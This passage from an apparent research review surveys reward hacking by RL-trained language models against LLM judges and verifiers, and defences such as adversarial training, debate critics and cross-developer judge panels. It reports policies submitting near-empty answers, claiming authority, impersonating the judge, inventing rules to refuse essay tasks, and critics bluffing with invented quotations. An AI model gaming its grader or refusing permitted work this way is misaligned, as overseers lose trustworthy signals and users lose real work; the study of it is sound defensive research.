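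On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in only one of three. Exposure also helps explain this difference, since the original's highest exposure passed 1.92 only in the run where the policy exploited it. The counts alone are weak evidence that the fine-tuned verifier is easier to exploit. If four of the six runs would have ended in exploitation whichever judge was used, all three of the fine-tuned verifier's runs would be among those four by chance one time in five.

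The false-positive rate still helps predict which patterns policies will exploit. Lyu and colleagues measured how often each score ranked an exploited pattern above one that policies left alone. Across the 24 runs with their four main judges, the figure was 97% for exposure, 94% for the false-positive rate, and 38% for a judge's overall accuracy, which is worse than guessing. Four judges are too few, however, to establish that accurate judges are more at risk.

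Planting exploits in a quarter of the examples is also artificial. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two kinds of exploit, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In one of these runs, the policy claimed authority for its answer 2.13% of the time and gave an empty explanation 0.59% of the time. The judge accepted the claim of authority on 61% of problems and the empty explanation on 90%, so their exposures were 3.3 and 1.4. The policy exploited the claim of authority first, even though the judge accepted empty explanations more often. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which exploit the policy would use first.

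Exploitation also began sooner when exposure was higher. In the main runs, it began at roughly step 280 divided by the exposure, or about step 43 for an exposure of 6.5 and step 146 for 1.92. But 1.92 is not a safe limit for other policies or longer runs. In three of the six further runs, a second exploit later replaced the first, even though its exposure was only between 0.9 and 1.5 at the start. Once most answers in a group contain the first exploit, the group's average reward approaches the rate at which the judge accepts that exploit. An exploit that the judge accepts more often then earns more than the average, and can replace the first if the policy still writes it occasionally.

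### Why hard problems matter

All 12 exploited runs used hard problems, which the starting policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. Runs on easy problems, which it had solved in five to seven attempts, were not exploited even when exploits had an exposure of 9.4.

GRPO's larger advantages for rare successes explain much of this difference. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer gets

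advantage = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones. This gave an accepted answer an advantage of about 1.8 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones, so each rewarded exploit changed the policy about 2.6 times as much on hard problems.

The judge also rejects some exploits, and these get a negative advantage. If it accepts an exploit with probability f, the average advantage is approximately

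(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

With f = 0.63, this is about +1.0 on hard problems and slightly below zero on easy ones. An exploit that works 63% of the time beats honest attempts that succeed 21% of the time, but not those that succeed 64% of the time. Lyu and colleagues multiplied this average by the propensity and got a better predictor than exposure. It ranked exploited patterns above the others 99% of the time, mainly because it gave low scores to exploits on easy problems. (The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of datasets, so difficulty may not be the only cause.)

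An earlier experiment on arithmetic tasks, by Egashira and colleagues, suggests the same. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the loss of accuracy in that experiment tracked the exploit's advantage multiplied by its initial frequency. One exploit that the verifier accepted only half the time did not spread, because its advantage over other answers was too small.

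This is a difficulty for developers, because a policy has the most to learn from problems it can't yet solve. The formulas assume a reward of 1 or 0, so they don't apply directly to Liu and colleagues' scores from 0 to 9. But with those scores too, an exploit beats its group's average more easily when honest attempts score badly.

### Fine-tuned verifiers that held up

xVerify is a family of non-reasoning verifiers. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, fine-tuned them on about 43,000 examples, starting with answers by 15 language models to questions from 17 datasets. GPT-4o labelled every collected example twice, and humans checked the harder maths and the cases where its labels disagreed. The researchers also rewrote many answers in equivalent forms, with different notation or a different final sentence, so that the verifier would rely less on wording.

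In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, xVerify with 0.5 billion parameters accepted each planted exploit on at most 0.4% of problems. For an answer that the policy writes 4% of the time, the exposure would be at most 0.04. No policy exploited xVerify in six runs, and it was more accurate than the fine-tuned verifier that policies exploited (0.985 against 0.979). Huang and colleagues trained a policy with the 3-billion-parameter version in their hybrid verifier, and the policy's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades at every checkpoint they report, up to step 550.

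General-Verifier comes closest to a distilled judge. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) built it for *General-Reasoner* by fine-tuning a Qwen maths model with 1.5 billion parameters on evaluations by Google's Gemini 2.0, training it to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *RLPR* (2025) describes General-Verifier as distilled from Gemini 2.0.

The table combines Huang and colleagues' static tests with the outcomes of their training runs.

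| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Exploits accepted | Did the policy exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 12.3% | No |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 0.73 | 0.62 | 18.8% | Yes |
| General-Verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 7.7% | No |
| xVerify (3 billion) | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.4% | No |

General-Verifier was more accurate than the verifier that was trained on its own traces and accepted fewer than half as many exploits. The chat version of the Qwen model General-Verifier was built from, which had no training as a verifier, accepted 23.7% of exploits. In this case, fine-tuning seems to have made the judge both more accurate and harder to exploit. That fits Liu and colleagues' finding that a stronger judge's reasoning helps. But nobody trained a version on Gemini's verdicts alone, so the benefit may not come from the traces. General-Verifier still accepted 28.5%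 of empty explanations and 22.1% of claims of authority.

Huang and colleagues recommend verifiers like xVerify, arguing that these verifiers write no reasoning trace for an exploit to mislead. But policies exploited every non-reasoning judge in Liu and colleagues' study. xVerify has an easier task than grading open-ended responses, because it compares each answer with a reference answer. Its varied training data may also have helped it resist exploits. So leaving out the trace is unlikely to be enough to prevent exploitation when there is no reference answer.

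A general model can also reject known exploits without being fine-tuned as a verifier. Qwen3.8-27B accepted one of the 14 kinds of exploit on 1.5% of problems, another on 0.4%, and no others. It accepted so few that Lyu and colleagues didn't train a policy against it. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a slightly larger model released in the same year, accepted a single symbol on 84.7% of problems and almost nothing else. These tests covered only known exploits.

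### Which errors a policy can use

Accuracy counts every error equally, but a policy benefits only from errors it can produce repeatedly. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) show this outside maths in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. Their policy, a model with 4 billion parameters, had to explain why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request. A program could calculate exactly which factors mattered, so the researchers always knew the true quality of an explanation. They trained the policy with deliberately faulty verifiers.

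One verifier checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. It preferred the worse of two explanations half the time. It soon gave every explanation the maximum score, so the policy stopped learning and true quality fell only from 0.731 to 0.714.

Another verifier checked whether the factors in the explanation were enough to determine the decision. It preferred the worse explanation only 21% of the time, but it didn't penalise irrelevant factors, so the policy learned to list far more than it needed. The policy's score from the verifier reached 0.940 while true quality fell to 0.667, compared with an average of 0.871 after training on the exact reward. The verifier that ranked explanations better did more harm because its errors rewarded something the policy could easily do.

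An exploit is also more useful if it works on many problems. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied a tiny model trained on 64 multiplication problems. On each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong one, so its false-positive rate never changed. When the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell from about 13% to 2.5% during training. That share ended at 16% on average when all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer.

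The problems share the model's weights, so rejecting an answer on one problem makes that answer less likely on the others too. The ten runs behind the second average ended between 2% and 56%, and the direction of the change also depended on the learning rate. Still, the result may help explain why policies settle on answers with no content. A policy can try a single symbol on any problem, which it usually can't do with a particular wrong number.

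### Exploits that nobody planted

Lyu and colleagues studied one small policy on problems with whole-number answers and planted exploits that earlier papers had described. A larger policy may find exploits outside their list. The 12 main runs that showed exploitation came from only three starting policies, so they are not fully independent.

But planting isn't necessary for exploitation, because Huang and colleagues' policy discovered its exploits without it, after writing about 3.7 million answers in 450 steps. Lyu and colleagues' runs had only 76,800 answers each. Batch size also matters. At the natural rate of 19 degenerate answers in 174,760, a batch of 256 contains one about every 36 steps, while a batch of 8,192, which Huang and colleagues used, contains almost one per step.

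Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which policies found a judge's flaws by themselves. Ten training runs on maths problems differed only in their random seed, and five collapsed, mostly because the policy began to give empty answers. Huang and colleagues report just one clean run per dataset for General-Verifier and xVerify, so their results are limited evidence that these verifiers are safe.

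## What makes a judge harder to exploit?

A judge becomes harder to exploit when new information corrects its errors. This information can come from labelled examples of exploits, reference answers, a second judge or a critic, and each source corrects only the errors it can reveal. None of the studies of these sources used a judge trained on a stronger judge's reasoning traces, so we can only infer how much the sources would help such a judge.

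### Training on examples of exploits

The most direct remedy is to train the judge on exploits labeled as wrong. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this after one of their training runs collapsed. Their policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, typically a phrase that introduces a solution without giving one, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted them as correct.

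The researchers started with an existing dataset of 160,000 examples, each containing a question, a reference answer, a model's answer and a verdict from the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. They added 20,000 negative examples by having GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions and keeping only the first sentence of each, which usually restates the task. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on all 180,000 examples to make two verifiers called Master-RM. The verifiers learned from verdicts without reasoning traces.

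Zhao and colleagues tested the verifiers on ten near-empty answers that weren't in the training data: a blank space, three punctuation marks, and short opening phrases in four languages. The table gives the share of questions on which each verifier accepted these answers, averaged over five datasets.

| Verifier | Accepted on average | Worst case | Agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.89 |
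| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.85 |
| The 7B model, fine-tuned on the 160,000 verdicts | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM (7 billion) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM (32 billion) | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.89 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | – |

The last column is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

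If two judges each accept half of the answers, they agree 50% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.91 means they give the same verdict on 95.5% of the answers. Zhao and colleagues measured kappa on 2,500 ordinary answers. The negative examples therefore did not make the verifier noticeably worse at its normal task. Agreement is again a poor guide to how exploitable a judge is, since the 72-billion-parameter model agreed with GPT-4o almost as well as Master-RM did.

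Most of the improvement came before the negative examples were added. Fine-tuning on ordinary verdicts had already reduced the average acceptance rate for near-empty answers from 12.6% to 1.1%, although the prompt changed too. The teacher accepted 66.8% of these answers, so the student did not inherit the teacher's weakness. The dataset probably contained few such answers, so the student had little chance to learn the error from the teacher's verdicts. Reasoning traces on ordinary answers might pass on more of a teacher's habits than verdicts do, but nobody has compared the two for this weakness.

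The resistance extends to some extent to exploits that are absent from training. The added examples were all opening sentences, but Master-RM also rejected bare punctuation. However, all ten test answers lack a solution, and the verifier has a reference answer to compare them with. Detecting an invented rule or an error in the last line of a plausible solution is a different problem. Zhao and colleagues suggest that later work should look at phrases that usually come at the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked it. Their tests also used fixed answers, with no policy searching for new exploits.

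A simpler change is to remove the question from the prompt and leave only the answer and the reference. When Zhao and colleagues did this, the 72-billion-parameter model's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school maths problems. On general reasoning questions, it fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on one dataset but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on another. These results make it more likely that Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier was easier to fool partly because its prompt contained the problem.

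For a distilled judge, each negative example would need a reasoning trace that explains the rejection. The teacher can't write that trace unaided if it accepts the exploit, as gpt-oss-120b accepted the invented rules. A developer could tell the teacher the right verdict and ask for an explanation, as Chen and colleagues did with o3 for RM-R1, but somebody would first have to notice the exploit.

### Blocking a known exploit

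A developer who knows an exploit can also use a fixed rule to reject answers that rely on it, without changing the judge. Lyu and colleagues tested this by repeating four of their runs with one kind of answer blocked throughout.

In two runs, they blocked the exploit that the judge accepted most often. The policy had started with a different exploit, and it still did. In the other two runs, they blocked the exploit that had taken over in the original run. Another kind of answer took over instead, only 10 and 20 steps later than the original exploit had.

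The short delay fits their timing rule, which puts the onset at roughly step 280 divided by the exposure. If the two highest exposures are 4 and 3.5, blocking the top exploit moves the onset from step 70 to step 80. If the second exposure is only 1, the onset moves to step 280. Blocking an exploit therefore delays the onset substantially only when the next exploit has a much lower exposure.

Exposure correctly predicted the new first exploit in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the predicted exploit succeeded on 30% of problems, but the judge also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary answers. The exploit didn't spread because it earned little more reward than an average answer.

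These policies had been fine-tuned to produce 14 kinds of exploit, so they could always switch to another. An ordinary policy might need longer to find a replacement. On the other hand, Lyu and colleagues could write exact rules against the exploits because they had fixed forms, whereas the Llama policy in Liu and colleagues' study made up a new rule to suit each request. A filter that rejected all refusals would also reject appropriate ones, and the policy trained with pairwise comparisons didn't depend on refusing.

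### Updating the judge during training

A fixed judge becomes less reliable because the policy's answers change. Updating it on the latest answers solves this only if there is a way to tell which of them are good without relying on the judge.

One way to update a distilled judge is to have the teacher grade a sample of the policy's new answers, then train the student on those traces. This should reduce the student's errors in copying the teacher, because it would learn from the unusual answers on which it had been failing. But the teacher's own errors would remain. If the policy had already invented a rule that fools the teacher, the new traces would teach the student to accept that rule more reliably.

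*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* uses reference answers as the fresh source of truth. Its method, reinforced adversarial learning, trains two models in turn:

1. The policy answers a set of prompts.
2. The judge learns to tell these answers from the reference answers to the same prompts.
3. The policy trains with GRPO. Its reward is the probability that the judge gives to its answer being a reference answer.
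4. The cycle repeats with the new policy's answers.

The judge outputs one token and writes no trace. At first it can separate the two sets by superficial features such as length. Once the policy copies those features, the judge has to find another difference. An exploit likewise stops earning reward once the judge learns to recognize it as a sign of the policy's answers. The researchers skip updates when the judge is already classifying very accurately, because the policy can't learn from a judge that rejects everything.

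On three tasks the researchers had exact checkers, which they kept out of the method's reward. The policy trained with a large enough judge did at least as well as one trained on the true reward:

| Task | True reward | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 93.8% | 86.1% (0.6 billion) | 94.9% (4 billion) |
| Reaching a target number with given numbers, in code | 85.8% | 71.8% (1.7 billion) | 87.8% (32 billion) |
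| Working out a molecule's formula | 67.9% | 77.3% (8 billion) | 81.6% (32 billion) |

The comparison somewhat favours the new method, since its policies trained for more steps. On the chemistry task, plain supervised fine-tuning on the references did best, at 94.5%.

Another experiment compared an updated judge with a frozen one. The policy had to write abstracts of research papers, and its prompt did not mention that all the reference abstracts were biomedical. With a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, the reward rose steadily while the abstracts became nearly identical in subject, and by the end 125 of 128 were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With an updated 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, the policy wrote biomedical abstracts on varied subjects. The judges also differed in model and in how they compared texts, so updating may not explain the whole difference.

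This kind of judge rewards resemblance to the references, which isn't the same as quality. In the last experiment, the policy wrote abstracts for grant proposals from their titles alone. Biomedical researchers who saw one real and one generated abstract mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, no better than guessing. The policy had also learned to cite preliminary findings that didn't exist. Training was also unstable, with the judge's accuracy on new answers repeatedly falling and recovering. Its training data included old answers so that it would not forget the policy's earlier tricks.

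For essay writing, the method would probably discourage the Llama policy's refusals quickly, because reference essays don't cite rules against writing essays. But it needs a good supply of human or otherwise trusted answers, and it would replace the distilled judge's training objective.

### Finding the errors first

Another option is to train a policy specifically to exploit the judge, then correct the judge before using it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, did this with reward models. The difficulty is to recognise an exploit without human labels, and they used a second reward model for this. If R₁ is the score from the model under attack and R₂ the score from the second model, the attacking policy's reward is

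R₁ − λR₂

where λ is usually greater than 1. This applies only if R₁ is above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt. Otherwise the reward is R₁ minus a large constant. With λ = 2, an answer scored +2 by the first model and −1 by the second earns 2 + 2 = 4. An answer that both models score +2 earns 2 − 4 = −2.

The attack worked more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, one of which had 340 billion parameters. The models gave high scores to answers without punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle. The researchers then paired about 1,000 such answers with ordinary ones, marked the ordinary ones as better, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the corrected models could go three times as many steps before showing reward hacking.

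This approach treats the second model's scores as correct, and the researchers checked how far they can be trusted. They trained two reward models on labels from a gold model and measured how the gap between the two models' scores related to the gold score. A wider gap went with a lower gold score for the attacking policy's answers (a correlation of −0.70), but there was almost no relation for ordinary answers (−0.05). Large disagreements are therefore good evidence of an exploit, while small ones are mostly noise.

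The method will miss exploits that fool both models, because the formula gives the attacker a low reward for them and the attacker learns to avoid them. If the first model were a distilled judge and the second its teacher, the search would find copying errors, where the student overrates an answer and the teacher doesn't. Distillation from long traces already seems to reduce these errors. Finding the teacher's own errors would require a second judge that doesn't share them.

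*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports evidence that adversarial training makes reward models harder to exploit. Its experiments compared Llama policies, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, trained against reward models with and without adversarial training. Policies trained against the adversarially trained reward models drifted less from their starting point. A language model acting as judge also preferred their answers, though that judge could have weaknesses of its own.

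Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, freeze the reward model and train a separate auditor. One policy searches for exploits, and the auditor learns to recognise them from the reward model's activations. An auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. The attacks also transferred, since a policy trained to cheat on code became more sycophantic. Anyone who distils a judge has its weights and could train a similar auditor on its activations, but what the auditor learned would still depend on which exploits the attacking policy had found.

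### Combining several judges

A panel might cover a single judge's blind spots. The simplest panel is one judge asked several times. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight verdicts from the same judge for every answer in their plain RLAIF runs, and the policy still exploited the judge. Averaging removes the random variation between verdicts, but an answer that fools the judge 90% of the time still earns about 0.9.

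Majority voting can make a judge easier to exploit. If each of five independent votes has a 70% chance of accepting an exploit, the majority accepts it 84% of the time, but if each has a 30% chance, that drops to 16%. Zhao and colleagues had two Qwen2.5 models reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts. The 72-billion-parameter model then accepted fewer near-empty answers (50.9%, down from 66.8%), but the 7-billion-parameter model accepted more (40.4%, up from 12.6%). They changed the reasoning and the voting together, so either could be responsible.

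Bukharin and colleagues summarise several earlier studies as showing that ensembles of reward models slow reward hacking but don't prevent it. In one of these studies, from 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies against ensembles. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Some exploits still worked because every member made the same mistake.

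Judges distilled from one teacher are likely to share many of its errors. Suppose that an honest attempt scores 6 with each of three students. An exploit of one student's copying error might score 9, 2 and 2. The average is 4.3 and the minimum is 2, so the exploit earns less than honest work whether the scores are averaged or the lowest is used. An exploit of the teacher's own error would score 9 with all three, and no way of combining the scores would reveal it. Adding more students further reduces the effect of copying errors but not the effect of the teacher's error.

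Judges trained on different teachers' reasoning traces should share fewer errors. They may still share some, since GPT-4.1 gave high scores to a policy trained against a judge that had learned from gpt-oss-120b. A panel of reasoning judges would also take a lot of compute, because a single one already takes half the compute of a training run.

### Adding a critic

In debate, a second model argues against the answer before the judge decides. Kenton and colleagues used debate to train a policy from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths. The judge was a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that solves 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it.

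The same policy acts as generator and critic. It first writes a solution to a problem, then reads the problem and the solution and writes a short critique. The judge reads all three and decides eight times whether the final answer is correct. If it accepts the answer six of those times, the generator's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Neither reward uses the answer key.

The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

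MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a guessing judge has an MCC of about 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the wrong ones. It is right 84% of the time, and its MCC is 0.61. If it later accepts 68 correct and 27 wrong answers, it is still right 71% of the time, but its MCC falls to 0.15.

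Under plain RLAIF, the MCC fell steadily while the reward rose. The policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its answers contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and the impersonation did not develop, though the generator sometimes still declared a problem flawed.

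| Training | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Plain RLAIF | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| True rewards | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between plain RLAIF and training on true rewards. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The evidence comes from three plain RLAIF runs, four debate runs and one run with true rewards. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the generator. Slower training alone could have delayed some of the exploitation, although it wouldn't obviously raise the peak. Preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than plain RLAIF, so training the critic alongside the generator seems to matter.

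Other changes to the format didn't help. When the judge compared two solutions instead of reading a critique, the policy exploited it faster than under plain RLAIF. When the generator had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell sharply.

### When the critic exploits the judge

A critic earns its reward by persuading the judge, so it can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, critiques grew long and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of 50 to 150 words and a penalty for exceeding them. But the limits also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

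The critic was prompted to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end, despite the prompt, it rarely conceded that a solution was correct and sometimes quibbled over the wording of the problem. These quibbles seldom won a majority of the judge's verdicts.

The critic behaved worse when the judge was weakened by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution and bluffed about errors, and the judge often believed it. Letting the generator reply to the critique restored accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference.

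Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters in a similar setup with a Qwen3 model. According to Kenton and colleagues, the generator's accuracy rose there too, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections, and the exploitation got worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen3 model could already solve most of the problems it was given, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason. It isn't clear that this explains the different result.

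*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a critic helps without any training only when two conditions both hold. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the opening argument. The judge must also treat the critic's objections as claims to check, not just summarise them.

The second condition is the doubtful one for a judge distilled from gpt-oss-120b. The Llama policy's refusals cite a rule that isn't in the user's request. A critic could point this out in one sentence, and the judge could confirm it by rereading the request. But a judge that accepts an invented rule from an answer may accept one from a critic too. The critic could then defeat good essays by citing requirements that the user never set. The judge would also have to learn from evaluations of debates, since its training examples contained only a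 prompt and an answer. And many weaknesses of an essay are matters of taste, which a judge can't check the way it checks a line of arithmetic.

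## How can one tell that a policy is exploiting its judge?

A developer can detect exploitation by grading the policy's answers with something that doesn't share the judge's errors. For a distilled judge, this rules out the teacher, because the judge learned to grade by copying it. Other checks are more independent, but each has gaps.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
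| Training reward | Whether the policy is getting better at pleasing its judge | Whether the answers are improving |
| The teacher's score | Errors the student made in copying the teacher | Errors the student and teacher share |
| A judge from another developer | Errors specific to the teacher or to its developer's models | Errors common to most judges, and flaws in a rubric that both judges use |
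| A public benchmark graded by a model | Whether gains carry over to other prompts and another judge | Exploits that also fool the benchmark's judge |
| A hidden answer key | Wrong final answers, and when accuracy peaks | Bad reasoning behind a right answer, and everything on tasks without a key |
| People reading samples | Any exploit that a reader can recognise | Rare exploits, and errors that look plausible |

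### The reward and the teacher's score

Testing a model on prompts it hasn't trained on, which is how developers usually detect overfitting, doesn't work for detecting exploitation, because an exploit often works on new prompts too. Liu and colleagues' policies got near-perfect scores on held-out prompts. Kenton and colleagues even found a smaller gap between training and validation reward with an AI judge than with true rewards.

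If the teacher's score falls while the reward rises, as it did with Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning judges, the policy is probably exploiting an error that the teacher doesn't share. If both scores rise, one can't tell from them whether the answers are improving or the policy has found an error that both judges share. Grading more answers with the teacher doesn't help, because its scores contain no information about its own errors.

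### A judge from another developer

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 policies with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judging answers against medical and science rubrics. Every 20 steps, they also had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the policy's answers to a separate benchmark. Claude costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so they could afford it for occasional checks but not for every training answer.

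On the medical benchmark, both judges' scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On the science benchmark, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

Yang and colleagues rely on the direction of the two curves, not the size of the gap between them. If one judge is always 20 points stricter than another, its curve is lower but has the same shape, so a constant difference in strictness can't explain why one curve falls while the other rises. But a second judge's errors can change as the policy changes. For example, its scores would fall if it disliked long answers and the policy's answers were getting longer. The researchers therefore also examined the answers and the criteria on which the judges disagreed, and found signs of template-like shortcuts.

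The experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* use a panel of three judges from different developers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the training judge. At every 25th step, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to accept:

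exploitation rate = weight of newly accepted criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly accepted criteria

If the training judge newly accepts criteria with a total weight of 20, and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 9 of that 20, the exploitation rate is 45%. A criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel judge accepts it, so the measure is conservative.

| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
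|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A rise in the rate during training is the sign of exploitation, because a high rate at the start may just mean that the judge makes many mistakes. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise on the medical prompts under GPT-4o-mini.

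The two training judges made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, treated an unstated point as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. Someone auditing a rubric judge could look for these errors first.

gpt-oss-120b is also the teacher that Liu and colleagues' Llama policy fooled. It may have held up better here because it checked specific criteria instead of giving an overall score. But the medical runs also ended before step 500, while the scores in Liu and colleagues' runs didn't rise sharply until step 700 or later. The results therefore don't show that gpt-oss-120b would withstand longer training.

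### How far to trust the panel

The researchers compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies passes and how well it identifies fails. The panel judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3, gpt-oss-120b scored about 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 on medicine and 74.5 on science.

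By this measure, the panel agrees with the experts no more closely than gpt-oss-120b does. When the panel and gpt-oss-120b disagree, it isn't clear which is right, so some of the 15–28% may be the panel's mistakes. The test also used answers from GPT-4 models that nobody had optimised against a judge, so it doesn't show how well the panel handles exploits. Each panel judge agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria, but judges can agree because they make the same mistakes.

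A second judge is more informative if it comes from a different developer than the teacher. Arena-Hard-V2's default judges are GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1, which comes from the same developer as their teacher, because its versions are more clearly labelled and results are easier to reproduce.

### When the judges share a rubric

Even judges from different developers can miss an exploit if they all grade with the same flawed rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a panel of three such judges compared a medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the model it started from. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when grading with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when grading without it.

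On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics may explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% required the judge to verify a fact or check that something was absent. The policy could therefore raise its score by adding material, even incorrect material.

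The prompt for grading without the rubric may have exaggerated the reversal, because it included instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several mistakes. Still, grading some answers without the rubric is an easy way to find problems that its criteria don't cover.

### Experiments with a planted bias

In normal training, nobody knows exactly when exploitation begins, which makes it hard to test methods for detecting it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known bias to the reward:

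reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, a friendly closing phrase, self-praise and a fixed format. For each feature, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B once on instruction-following prompts and once on health prompts. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the feature may have been too rare for the policy to discover.

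The researchers dated the onset of exploitation to the point when both the average gap between the reward and the ordinary score had reached a threshold and the feature was common among the highest-scoring answers. Answers with the feature receive a bonus of 0.5, so an average gap of 0.10 means a fifth of the answers have it. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common result as the onset.

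| Prompts and rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset step (range across thresholds) | Best detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, friendly closing | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Health, certain words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Instructions, certain words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Instructions, fixed format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
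| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a feature appearing in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. If 20% of good answers and 30% of bad ones contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.2/0.8) / (0.3/0.7), or 0.58. Exploitation generally began later when the ratio was lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature is common in good answers, training on real quality also makes it more frequent, so the policy discovers the bonus sooner. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly.

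In this experiment, Qwen3.5-27B both produced the ordinary score and checked for the feature, so the ordinary score is not an independent measure of quality. The gap between the reward and the ordinary score always equals the bonus. If the policy exploited one of Qwen3.5-27B's own weaknesses, both scores would rise and the gap would not reveal it. A teacher's score has the same limitation when used to check its student.

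### Finding exploits in training logs

Wang and colleagues also built a detector, a language model that uses analysis tools to search the training logs for exploits. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and rewards, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, generates a hypothesis about what has changed, and then narrows down when the change began.

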